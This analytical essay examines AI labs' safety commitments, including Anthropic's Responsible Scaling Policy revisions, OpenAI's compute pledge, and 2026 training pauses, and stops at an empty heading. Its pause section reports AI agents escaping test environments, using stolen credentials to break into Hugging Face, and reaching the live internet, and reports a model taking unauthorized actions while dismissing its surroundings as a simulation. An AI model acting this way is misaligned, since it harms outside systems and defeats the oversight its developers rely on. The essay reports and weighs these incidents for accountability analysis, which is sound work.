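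Many independent experts share the worry about long-term danger, which is good evidence that companies didn't invent it. Their agreement can't show how honestly a company uses the worry, because a cynical marketing department would also want to use a worry that experts share. It also doesn't show whether a given model can break into a browser.

The second reason is stronger. Alexander links to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence with other people concerned about AI safety, years before Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety and worried about an arms race between companies. These statements are an index in Spence's sense because they are too old to have been faked to sell Mythos, and they make it much less likely that the warnings are pure invention.

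But someone who has expected danger for over a decade may also see it too early and warn about models that turn out to be harmless. A warning from Amodei is therefore better evidence of what he believes than of what the model can do. GPT-2 fits this pattern, since Amodei also helped write its announcement. Alexander's argument also doesn't rule out mixed motives, since sincere people can let their marketing staff make the most of a real finding.

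Whether it would be foolish for a company to exaggerate a model's danger depends on what the company gains and loses. A warning can attract regulators, frighten customers and encourage rivals to catch up. But Marcus observed that Anthropic's value rose sharply after one such warning. Investors may have been responding to the model's abilities rather than the warning, and outsiders cannot separate the two.

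Alexander's points, even if all correct, don't show that the restriction worked. Mozilla's hundreds of repairs would protect Firefox users just as well if Anthropic's leaders had cared only about sales. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described the result as time for defenders to find and fix flaws. Readers need repair rates and attack statistics to judge that claim, and can't judge it from Amodei's opinions in 2013.

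### What forum threads leave out

Forum threads show which arguments exist but are poor evidence of how many people accept them. People with strong feelings are more likely to comment, and a few users can dominate a thread. In AbuAssar's thread, one user, Qhemlomo, posted at least nine comments praising AI's progress. Most users write under invented names, so readers usually can't tell a security engineer from a student, a competitor or an investor.

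Votes on Hacker News don't reliably show agreement. People may vote for a comment because they agree with it, because it made them laugh or because they want others to see the reply. The site ranks stories by votes, age and number of comments (Meakpaiboonwattana, Tarntong and colleagues, 2025, *Social Media Reactions to Open Source Promotions*), and a story can also rise because people are angry about it.

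Tone is also hard to judge. Two of Meakpaiboonwattana's colleagues, both experienced in software development, separately labeled 385 Hacker News comments about AI projects as positive, negative or neutral. Their agreement was 0.63 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Those comments were mostly straightforward reactions to software, whereas comments about Anthropic are often sarcastic. For example, killerstorm wrote "Brilliant marketing" to mean that the restrictions were terrible for business, and someone counting hostile phrases would misclassify that remark.

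Early comments may reflect what people already believed more than how they weighed the evidence. On launch day, endunless dismissed the announcement as unconfirmed company research 21 minutes after the thread opened, too soon for anyone to have studied the long technical post carefully. Later that night, jjcm reported having read the full 250-page system card and being impressed, but said they had time because they were more or less retired. Most working engineers don't have time to read that much in an evening.

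The threads also leave out the views of the majority, who don't post. An engineer who thinks a restricted release is sensible has little to add and may not comment. In April, the people best placed to judge Mythos Preview were using it at partner companies and may not have been free to discuss it. Surveys reach some people who never post, but they have covered trust in companies generally, not withheld models.

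## Written safety promises and what happened to them

Readers who can't check a lab's latest announcement can look at what happened to its earlier promises. In the best-documented case, Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, then withdrew the pledge in February 2026. OpenAI also pledged in 2023 to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team.

### The 2023 pledge to pause

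The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on September 19, 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Each higher level required stronger safeguards against misuse and theft.

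Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with the safety procedures for the relevant level. Scaling meant making models more capable, whether through more computing power or better methods.

To know when to stop, the company said it would test a model every three months and whenever the model's effective compute grew fourfold. (Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without recent improvements in method.) It aimed to design tests that would give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model became dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided a warning would have about four times as much effective compute at the next test, still below the danger level.

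Anthropic promised to stop training and investigate if a test indicated danger before the safeguards were ready. If the test turned out to be too cautious, Anthropic could resume training after writing a better one and updating the policy. Otherwise, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

The policy left Anthropic two ways out of its commitments. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic created to hold itself accountable. Anthropic might also loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Ordinary competition did not qualify as an emergency. In a footnote about measuring risk, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous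 language models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

Anthropic encouraged people to take the pledge seriously. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, an undated response to the British government, Anthropic described the policy as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting" and singled out the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable part.

### Smaller changes before the large one

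The second version, in October 2024, left more to Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic (2026) admitted in its public version history that it had fallen short of the original policy in several small ways. For instance, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The new version extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the fixed sixfold margin, which Anthropic said it couldn't predict with confidence. It also replaced the tests named in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the danger level.

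There were sensible reasons for these changes, but together they made a breach harder to identify. People can agree much more easily on whether a company ran a particular test than on whether its argument was strong enough.

GovAI noted that the second version also widened the emergency exception. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

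Outsiders noticed more changes in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The company turned on its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. A journalist's article, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (Lovely, 2025), pointed out that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", including tests for early warning signs. The policy in effect at the release described which capabilities would call for ASL-4 but didn't include those tests.

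A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but not prominently. It recorded in the change log at the back of the policy that in March 2025 it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. The entry for that date in its online version history mentions only the replacement commitment.

Another change took effect on May 14, about a week before the release. The ASL-3 security standard had made an exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", whom it wasn't expected to stop. The exception now covered any employee who had continuing access to systems that process the model's weights, or who could request temporary access. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft. It also said that relatively few employees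 could steal a model.

This reasoning may be right, but the timing suggests that Anthropic changed the standard because it couldn't meet it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, partly supports this interpretation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that some people thought the company was trying to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access, and that this would have been unrealistic in the time available.

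### What version 3 removed and added

Version 3, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The table compares the new wording with the 2023 policy, and its first row also includes the May 2025 version.

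| Subject | Earlier wording | February 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| What the policy is | A "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | A "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks" |
| Stopping | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safeguards fall behind | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (about the recommendations for the industry) |
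| Safeguards still to be built | "difficult, binding constraints" | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |
| Dangerous models at other companies | No excuse for similar danger from Anthropic's own | "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole" |

An appendix to the current version, 3.4, still contains a conditional form of the pledge. Anthropic promises to delay development if it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. Anthropic would also delay if every competitor with such a model had strong safeguards and its own were worse. Anthropic decides whether these conditions hold, and warns that it will often lack the information to be sure.

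According to GovAI, the rewrite didn't weaken any safeguard already in place. But security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves became a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic dropped a duty that might soon have applied. Under the old rules, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, Anthropic had to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached this threshold but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It removed the threshold two weeks later. However, it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which served a similar purpose.

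Anthropic replaced the old pledge with new reporting duties. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The reports also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by what its rivals are doing, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to warn the public and regulators. If rivals' actions are a major part of the justification, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it says it will try not to weaken simply because it can't meet them.

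Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out so much that readers can't meaningfully assess its conclusions. Karnofsky says the company wanted to start regular reviews much sooner but was reluctant to promise them before it had experience with them. It also had trouble finding impartial reviewers, partly because many of its employees have friends in AI safety organizations or might donate to them.

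Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. In April it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, which makes the reviews harder for management to control. In July it stopped promising to show the unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

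Anthropic has repeatedly changed its definition of a highly capable model, even though the definition determines when outside review becomes mandatory and when the conditional promises to delay apply. In February, the threshold was a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under the July version, a model also qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The pace-of-progress test isn't met if AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

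### Was the pledge ever binding?

Karnofsky accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had irrevocably bound itself to its policy, and says the company is responsible for that impression. But he argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He never saw a voluntary pause as a main goal of such policies. He wanted them to push companies to build safeguards quickly and to give regulators tested practices to copy.

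Karnofsky also argues that the old rules had begun to do harm. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, potentially for years, because it had no realistic way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves in time. This created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models were less capable or its safeguards stronger. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but he expects people to assess risks more honestly when their conclusions don't automatically trigger a pause.

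Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to slow down. Nine months after turning on the ASL-3 safeguards, and despite running a large randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a lab that paused on such uncertain evidence would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit staff.

He thinks goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He credits the old policy with getting many teams to cooperate on defenses against jailbreaks, which he doesn't think Anthropic would have built otherwise. The requirements for the higher levels were so far out of reach that they didn't create the same urgency. He compares this to running a 5K, where he gets a better time by aiming for a personal record than for a world record.

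Critics on LessWrong focused on what Anthropic had led people to believe. One wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out of its commitments, and that outsiders should hold it accountable. Another said that people had made career decisions based on the pledge. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. Some critics also raised his financial interest in the company through his marriage to its president, Daniela Amodei.

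A defender of the policy argued that the old text had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the text could be changed was a separate issue. The critics replied that the text therefore omitted the most important condition, which was that Anthropic's leaders would still have to think pausing was a good idea when the time came.

Comparing the versions settles part of this dispute. Karnofsky is right that the board could always amend the policy, but he overstates the original warning. In 2023, the exception covered a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, not competitors with weaker rules. Anthropic added the broader exception a year later. It could have done so from the start, since METR's 2023 introduction to such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested similar wording. So people who read the first version as a unilateral pledge were right.

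His argument about distorted incentives is stronger, partly because he is admitting something unflattering about his own company. But it equally supports letting someone outside the company decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Removing the automatic pause relieves some of the pressure to understate a model's risks, but a lab that wants to sell the model still has a reason to do so.

Some Hacker News commenters argued that only law can bind a company. State laws require large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but developers can still rewrite those frameworks. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also tiny compared with what a leading model can earn. The law would bind labs much more tightly if legislators set the required safeguards or restricted how companies could weaken their frameworks. GovAI notes that Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance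 framework for its legal duties, so some of the Responsible Scaling Policy may not be legally enforceable.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the effort 20% of "the compute we've secured to date". Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it close to 20%.

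Outsiders couldn't have discovered this themselves, because OpenAI hadn't published how much compute it had secured or when the team would receive its share. Suppose the company had secured 100,000 chip-years (a chip-year is one chip used for a year). It would owe the team 20,000 over four years. It could provide 5,000 a year, or 1,000 a year for three years and 17,000 in the last. A team that had received 800 after ten months would be far behind on the first schedule but almost on track on the second.

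Other parts of the pledge were unclear. "Secured" could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI could also have counted work by other teams toward the total, since research on making models follow instructions serves both safety and the product.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute later grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the total. That would still have been a lot for one research team, and its members could tell they weren't getting it. The public might never have learned of the shortfall if none of them had spoken up.

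In April 2025 OpenAI also revised its broader safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, which is its equivalent of Anthropic's policy. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly. Anthropic had added a similar exception six months earlier.

In 2026, OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after a security breach involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reported 20% overhead of its new monitoring is as unclear to outsiders as the 2023 pledge was, but an inspector could check it more easily because it is a current figure rather than a total to be reached over four years. A security breach is also a better reason to rewrite rules than finding them expensive. Whether the new rules are more binding than the old ones depends largely on who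 can change them and how.

### What makes a promise binding

A binding promise has a precise trigger, so people can agree on when it applies. Someone other than the lab decides whether the trigger has been met. The lab can't easily change the promise when it becomes inconvenient, and faces a penalty for breaking it. The table compares four promises by these standards.

| Promise | Trigger | Who decides whether it applies | Who can change it | Main penalty |
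|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause | Fairly precise, with scheduled tests | Anthropic | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust | Loss of reputation |
| Anthropic's 2026 promise to delay if it has a clear lead | Vague, since it depends on evidence about rivals | Anthropic | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust | Loss of reputation |
| Anthropic's 2026 promise to publish Risk Reports | Precise, every three to six months | Anyone can see whether a report is late | Anthropic's board, after consulting the Trust | Loss of reputation |
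| OpenAI's 2023 compute pledge | Vague, with no published total or schedule | OpenAI | OpenAI, with no published procedure | Loss of reputation |

The promise to publish Risk Reports is the easiest to check, but it requires the least sacrifice. A lab can publish every report on time and still release a dangerous model. The 2023 pledge would have restrained Anthropic much more if the company had kept it, but Anthropic could remove the pledge before it had to pause.

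This possibility adds a condition to the earlier one for tied hands. A lab that wants to escape a promise can either break it or amend it, and will presumably choose whichever costs less. Let G be what it gains by escaping, d × P the expected penalty for breaking the promise, and A the cost of amending it openly. If the lab cares only about money, it will keep the promise when

G < d × P and G < A

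Suppose a lab has promised to pause, and pausing would cost it $1 billion. The expected penalty for secretly breaking the promise is $2 billion, but openly amending it would cost only $300 million in lost goodwill, so the lab will amend it. Better monitoring or whistleblower protection wouldn't prevent this, because they only make secretly breaking the promise riskier.

Making promises harder to amend would help more. A lab could agree to wait, for example, six months before any weakening of its policy takes effect, so that it couldn't avoid a pause that was already due by amending the policy. Anthropic has no such waiting period. In its May 2025 policy, it promised to publish changes before they took effect, but its current policy allows it to publish them on the day they take effect.

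Another option is to give an outside body a veto over changes that weaken the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an obvious candidate, but it currently has only the right to be consulted about such changes. It would also need to be independent in practice. Lovely cites a TIME report that the Trust would appoint three of Anthropic's five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 the company's website listed only four directors in total.

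Karnofsky warns that rigid promises can force a company to spend effort on the wrong safeguards and encourage staff to follow the wording while ignoring the purpose. This is a good reason to let a company change its promises, but not to let it do so alone and with immediate effect. A veto only over changes that weaken the rules would still let the lab strengthen its safeguards immediately, but it would delay replacing a bad safeguard with a better one whenever people disagreed about which was stronger.

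### Should changing a promise openly count against a lab?

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without a strong presumption that loosening a commitment is bad. GovAI's analysts at first reacted negatively to version 3 but became more positive. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case, and preferred an honest change to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything.

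Openly revising a safety promise is a good sign about a lab's honesty. Anthropic published its new wording, explained it, and made the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. OpenAI's compute pledge seems to have lapsed without an announcement. If readers judged both labs equally harshly, labs would have less reason to be open about such changes.

Whether a revision casts doubt on a lab's other promises depends on why the lab made it. If a lab drops a safeguard because tests show that it doesn't work, readers have little reason to doubt the rest. But if it drops a promise because keeping it would be too expensive, they should expect it to drop other expensive promises too.

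Only some of Anthropic's reasons were new. The company learned from experience that the old rules put pressure on its risk assessments. But the risk of falling behind less careful rivals was already well known in 2023, when METR discussed it, and Karnofsky says the lack of strong regulation wasn't a recent discovery either. This is a reason to put less weight on Anthropic's promises about what it will do when safety becomes very costly, even for readers who think version 3 is the better policy.

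Outsiders also have difficulty judging a revision on its merits alone. Only people at Anthropic know how much the old rules distorted its decisions, and they are the ones who wanted the rules changed. A moderate presumption against weaker promises is reasonable here because it gives the lab a reason to publish evidence for the change.

A lab can also act more cautiously than its written promises require. Anthropic delayed pretraining in November 2026, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause.

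## Training pauses, resignations and dismissals in 2026

Anthropic's delay was the fourth time in about four months that a leading lab said it had paused or postponed training. Over the same period, a researcher resigned from Anthropic in alarm, more than 1,100 lab employees signed an open letter, and OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The table lists the four pauses.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | What outsiders could see |
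|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced August 18 | A break-in at Hugging Face by its agents, and signs that a coming model had dangerous hacking skills | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run, with no end date | Smaller training runs and tests | The break-in, but not the pause until OpenAI announced it |
| Anthropic, announced August 31 | Unauthorized actions by Claude models on real computer systems during tests | Hacking tests of unreleased models; riskier reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Other training | The incidents, but not the pause until most of the training had resumed |
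| OpenAI, September 20 to October 1 | An agent in training reached the live internet | All training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | An announcement within a week, while the pause was still on |
| Anthropic, November to at least January, announced November 30 | No incident, according to Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | Other research and development | Only the announcement |

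### Three pauses that followed accidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributed the August pause to this break-in and to early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules.

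The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. OpenAI wrote that its security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The cost of a paused run depends heavily on whether the lab can use the chips for other work. If a run uses 50,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, leaving them idle for two weeks would waste about $50 million. If the lab moves 90% of them to other useful work, it wastes about $5 million, plus whatever it loses by finishing the model later. Outsiders did not know how large OpenAI's paused runs were or how it used the chips during the pause.

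The 20% overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring is a share of the computing power used to run the monitored models, not of the company's total. OpenAI's post makes this clearer than most press reports do. If the monitored work took up a tenth of OpenAI's compute, the monitoring would add about 2% to the total. It would still use compute continuously, but much less than many readers probably imagined.

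Anthropic's pause followed two sets of incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that in three cases, a misconfigured test environment run by another company gave Anthropic's models internet access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions. Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' own behavior, including "motivated reasoning". *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence that they were real.

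Nolan reported that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described a narrower pause, covering the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks in which a model learns). Less than two weeks before the disclosure, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* had reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. Both statements could be true if the pause was too narrow to affect the company's overall pace, but someone who read only the earlier statement would not have known that Anthropic had paused any training.

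OpenAI's September pause was the broadest of the three. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the web address filter and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then extended the pause until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defenses with simulated attacks.

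Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI paused again because its August security upgrades had proved insufficient. In August, OpenAI had described new network controls meant to stop a model from reaching the internet through a single compromised service. It had only started putting them in place, and a month later a single gap was enough to let a model onto the internet. The August pause may have been sincere, but it did not make OpenAI's systems secure enough.

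These three pauses are fairly weak evidence that the labs take safety seriously, because the accidents left them little choice. Hugging Face knew about the break-in, outside investigators were examining it, and both labs were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. A lab that cared only about its reputation might well have paused too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar point about Anthropic's overall record. He thinks the company sometimes makes real sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes dictate its choice in ways outsiders can't easily see.

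OpenAI's explanation of the September accident is better evidence of credibility than the pause. The company admitted that its safety case, the structured argument that the training was acceptably safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Competitors and regulators can quote that admission against it for years. The explanation also lets engineers judge the failure for themselves, which they can't do from a statement that training has stopped.

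### Two essays about slowing down

On September 12, between OpenAI's two pauses, Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly as the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

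The essay proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to only one on its own, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two were coordination among AI companies in democratic countries and between governments, including authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that a coordinated approach would give labs more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He may be right, but a lab loses little by asking everyone to slow down together, so the call for coordination is weak evidence of sincerity.

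By then, some technical readers had stopped caring whether the labs were sincere. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that he had been inclined to think the calls for a slowdown were "purely performative". He now thought sincerity almost didn't matter, because the United States and China both had enormous incentives to keep going. He still wasn't persuaded that the labs meant it, but he had concluded that voluntary restraint was unlikely to hold even if they did.

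The second essay, on November 30, announced the six-week delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of security and alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. He presented the delay and several other measures as a demonstration that the company believed in the laws it was proposing. Because no accident had forced it, the delay could in principle reveal more about the company's intentions than the summer pauses did. Roon, a popular pseudonymous commentator on AI, had asked for this kind of delay on X after the summer pauses, urging the labs to slow down "proactively" next time.

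The essay also openly describes what Anthropic gains from its reputation. When a responsible practice draws recruits to Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may name whatever they think will help them get hired, which would give other companies a false impression of what matters to recruits.

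If the race works as Amodei hopes, it could make AI safer, but it will also make safety measures less useful for judging which labs are serious about safety, because unserious labs will copy them to attract staff and customers. A lab whose practices are copied has to keep finding new and more expensive ones to stand out.

### Was the delay part of the normal training cycle?

The main objection in StanislavKrym's LessWrong thread came from Archimedes, who suspected that Anthropic had reached an ordinary gap between pretraining runs. If so, it might have given up nothing by delaying.

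The earlier method for revising beliefs gives an estimate of how much this objection weakens the evidence. Suppose again that 40 of 100 labs are serious about safety. If 60% of the serious labs would announce such a delay, 24 would do so. Because a lab might give up nothing by making the announcement, suppose that 50% of the 60 unserious labs, or 30, would make it too. Of the 54 labs that announce a delay, 24 are serious, so a reader's confidence that such a lab is serious should rise from 40% to only about 44%.

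This is a much smaller change than the rise to 80% in the earlier example, where only 10% of unserious labs would have acted the same way. A reader who finds the objection plausible, even without proof, should therefore barely change their mind about the lab.

Jacob Young's reply that a whistleblower would expose a fake pause applies best to an outright lie. If Anthropic were secretly pretraining the model in December, many employees would know and could contradict the company with a simple fact. The kind of pause Archimedes suspects would be harder to expose. Suppose Anthropic had tentatively planned a November start that it was unlikely to meet, then moved it to January. Every statement in the announcement would be true, and an employee who found it misleading could offer little more than an opinion about how realistic the original date was.

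Afterimage, another commenter, didn't expect Amodei to fake a pause unless superintelligence was only a few months away, because faking one now would lose the company its credibility for very little gain. That is a good reason to believe that the delay is real, but it doesn't establish Anthropic's motive. The same reasoning applies to a lab that doesn't care about safety and wants to save its credibility for a more valuable deception later. It also implies that readers should become more suspicious of such announcements as AI gets more powerful.

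RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to stop altogether. Suppose a company thinks the chance of a good outcome is 80% if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if a competitor does. If the competitor will carry on regardless, stopping lowers that chance by 20 percentage points. A sincere company would then ask everyone to slow down, but keep going if others refused. This argument depends on the company's opinion of its own carefulness, and an unserious lab could easily think itself just as careful. But readers still can't treat the refusal to stop as proof of bad faith.

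RogerDearnaley's comment also makes two points that weaken his case, though he doesn't seem to notice. He pointed out that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn, and he thought Chinese companies were falling behind because American labs had made distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) harder. If so, Anthropic could delay in November without losing much ground to anyone. The delay would then be sensibly timed, but a smaller sacrifice than it would have been in the spring.

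### What the six weeks cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, losing the full six weeks would cut its lead nearly in half. It would lose less if its researchers used the time well, because the training run that starts in January will benefit from any methods they discover in the meantime.

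*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining a model would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the delay. The estimate assumes that Anthropic continues the rest of its research and development. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because progress in such a forecast depends mostly on research into better methods, and pretraining one model later does little to slow that research.

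The estimate doesn't measure how much revenue Anthropic lost. A company can lose a lot of revenue by selling a model six weeks late and still barely postpone the danger. The lost revenue matters more to readers judging whether Anthropic is sincere. Whether the delay makes anyone safer depends on the 2 to 3 days and on what the company fixes during the delay.

Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A count of repairs is more useful than a count of discoveries, but outsiders don't know how many of the issues were serious. Amodei also promised to extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, but he didn't publish a standard for satisfactory progress, so readers won't be able to tell in January whether the company has made enough.

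Investors don't seem to have been worried. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. If shareholders had thought the delay very expensive, the price should have fallen. This is only weak evidence that the delay cost little, because the stock had been trading for less than a month and other news may have moved it. The listing does make inventing a delay riskier, since a public company that did so would also be deceiving its shareholders.

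Several other steps described in the same essay may have cost more than the delay. Most clearly, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for catching misuse improved. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Amodei called these "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment", as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. A company that withholds a finished model gives up immediate sales. Outsiders can see whether the model is on sale, but not whether it was ready. Johnson's article conflates the release pause with the pretraining delay, so even attentive readers could have misunderstood which work had stopped.

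Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Lifland estimated that if the company kept this up throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the delay would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the full automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

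Whether the experimental waiting period matters more than the six-week delay depends on whether it lasts. The delay is already happening, but Anthropic could drop the waiting period after one model. By a rough calculation, a policy that would postpone full automation of AI research by 14 days, but only if it lasted, is worth more than a certain 3-day postponement if its chance of lasting is above 21%. Readers who trust Anthropic enough to think the waiting period has that chance have reason to consider it the more important announcement, though most headlines led with the delay.

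Amodei recommends that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted one only about a sixth to a quarter as long. The gap isn't hypocritical, because a company loses much less ground when its competitors have to wait too. But it gives a rough idea of how much delay Anthropic will accept on its own. Lifland estimated that the longer period would postpone the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, on the generous assumption that it began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model.

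The planned move of more than 100 engineers to safety work is expensive too. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that Anthropic is also replacing other companies' software with its own code to make its models harder to steal. Nolan had reported in September that about 150 product engineers had moved to security work since April. They could have been building products to sell instead. But companies also need good security to protect their trade secrets, so a lab that wasn't serious about safety would have made some of these moves as well.

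Together, these measures should persuade a reader more than the delay alone. If serious labs are twice as likely as unserious ones to hold back finished models, a reader who thought there was a 44% chance that the lab was serious after the pretraining delay should now think the chance is about 62%. The two decisions probably weren't independent, so the increase should be somewhat smaller.

Lifland's larger objection is that none of this is enough. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is at most about an eighth of that, and Lifland estimates the actual effect at under 1%. A reader can accept that Anthropic made a real sacrifice and still think it did little to reduce the risk.

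### A resignation and an open letter

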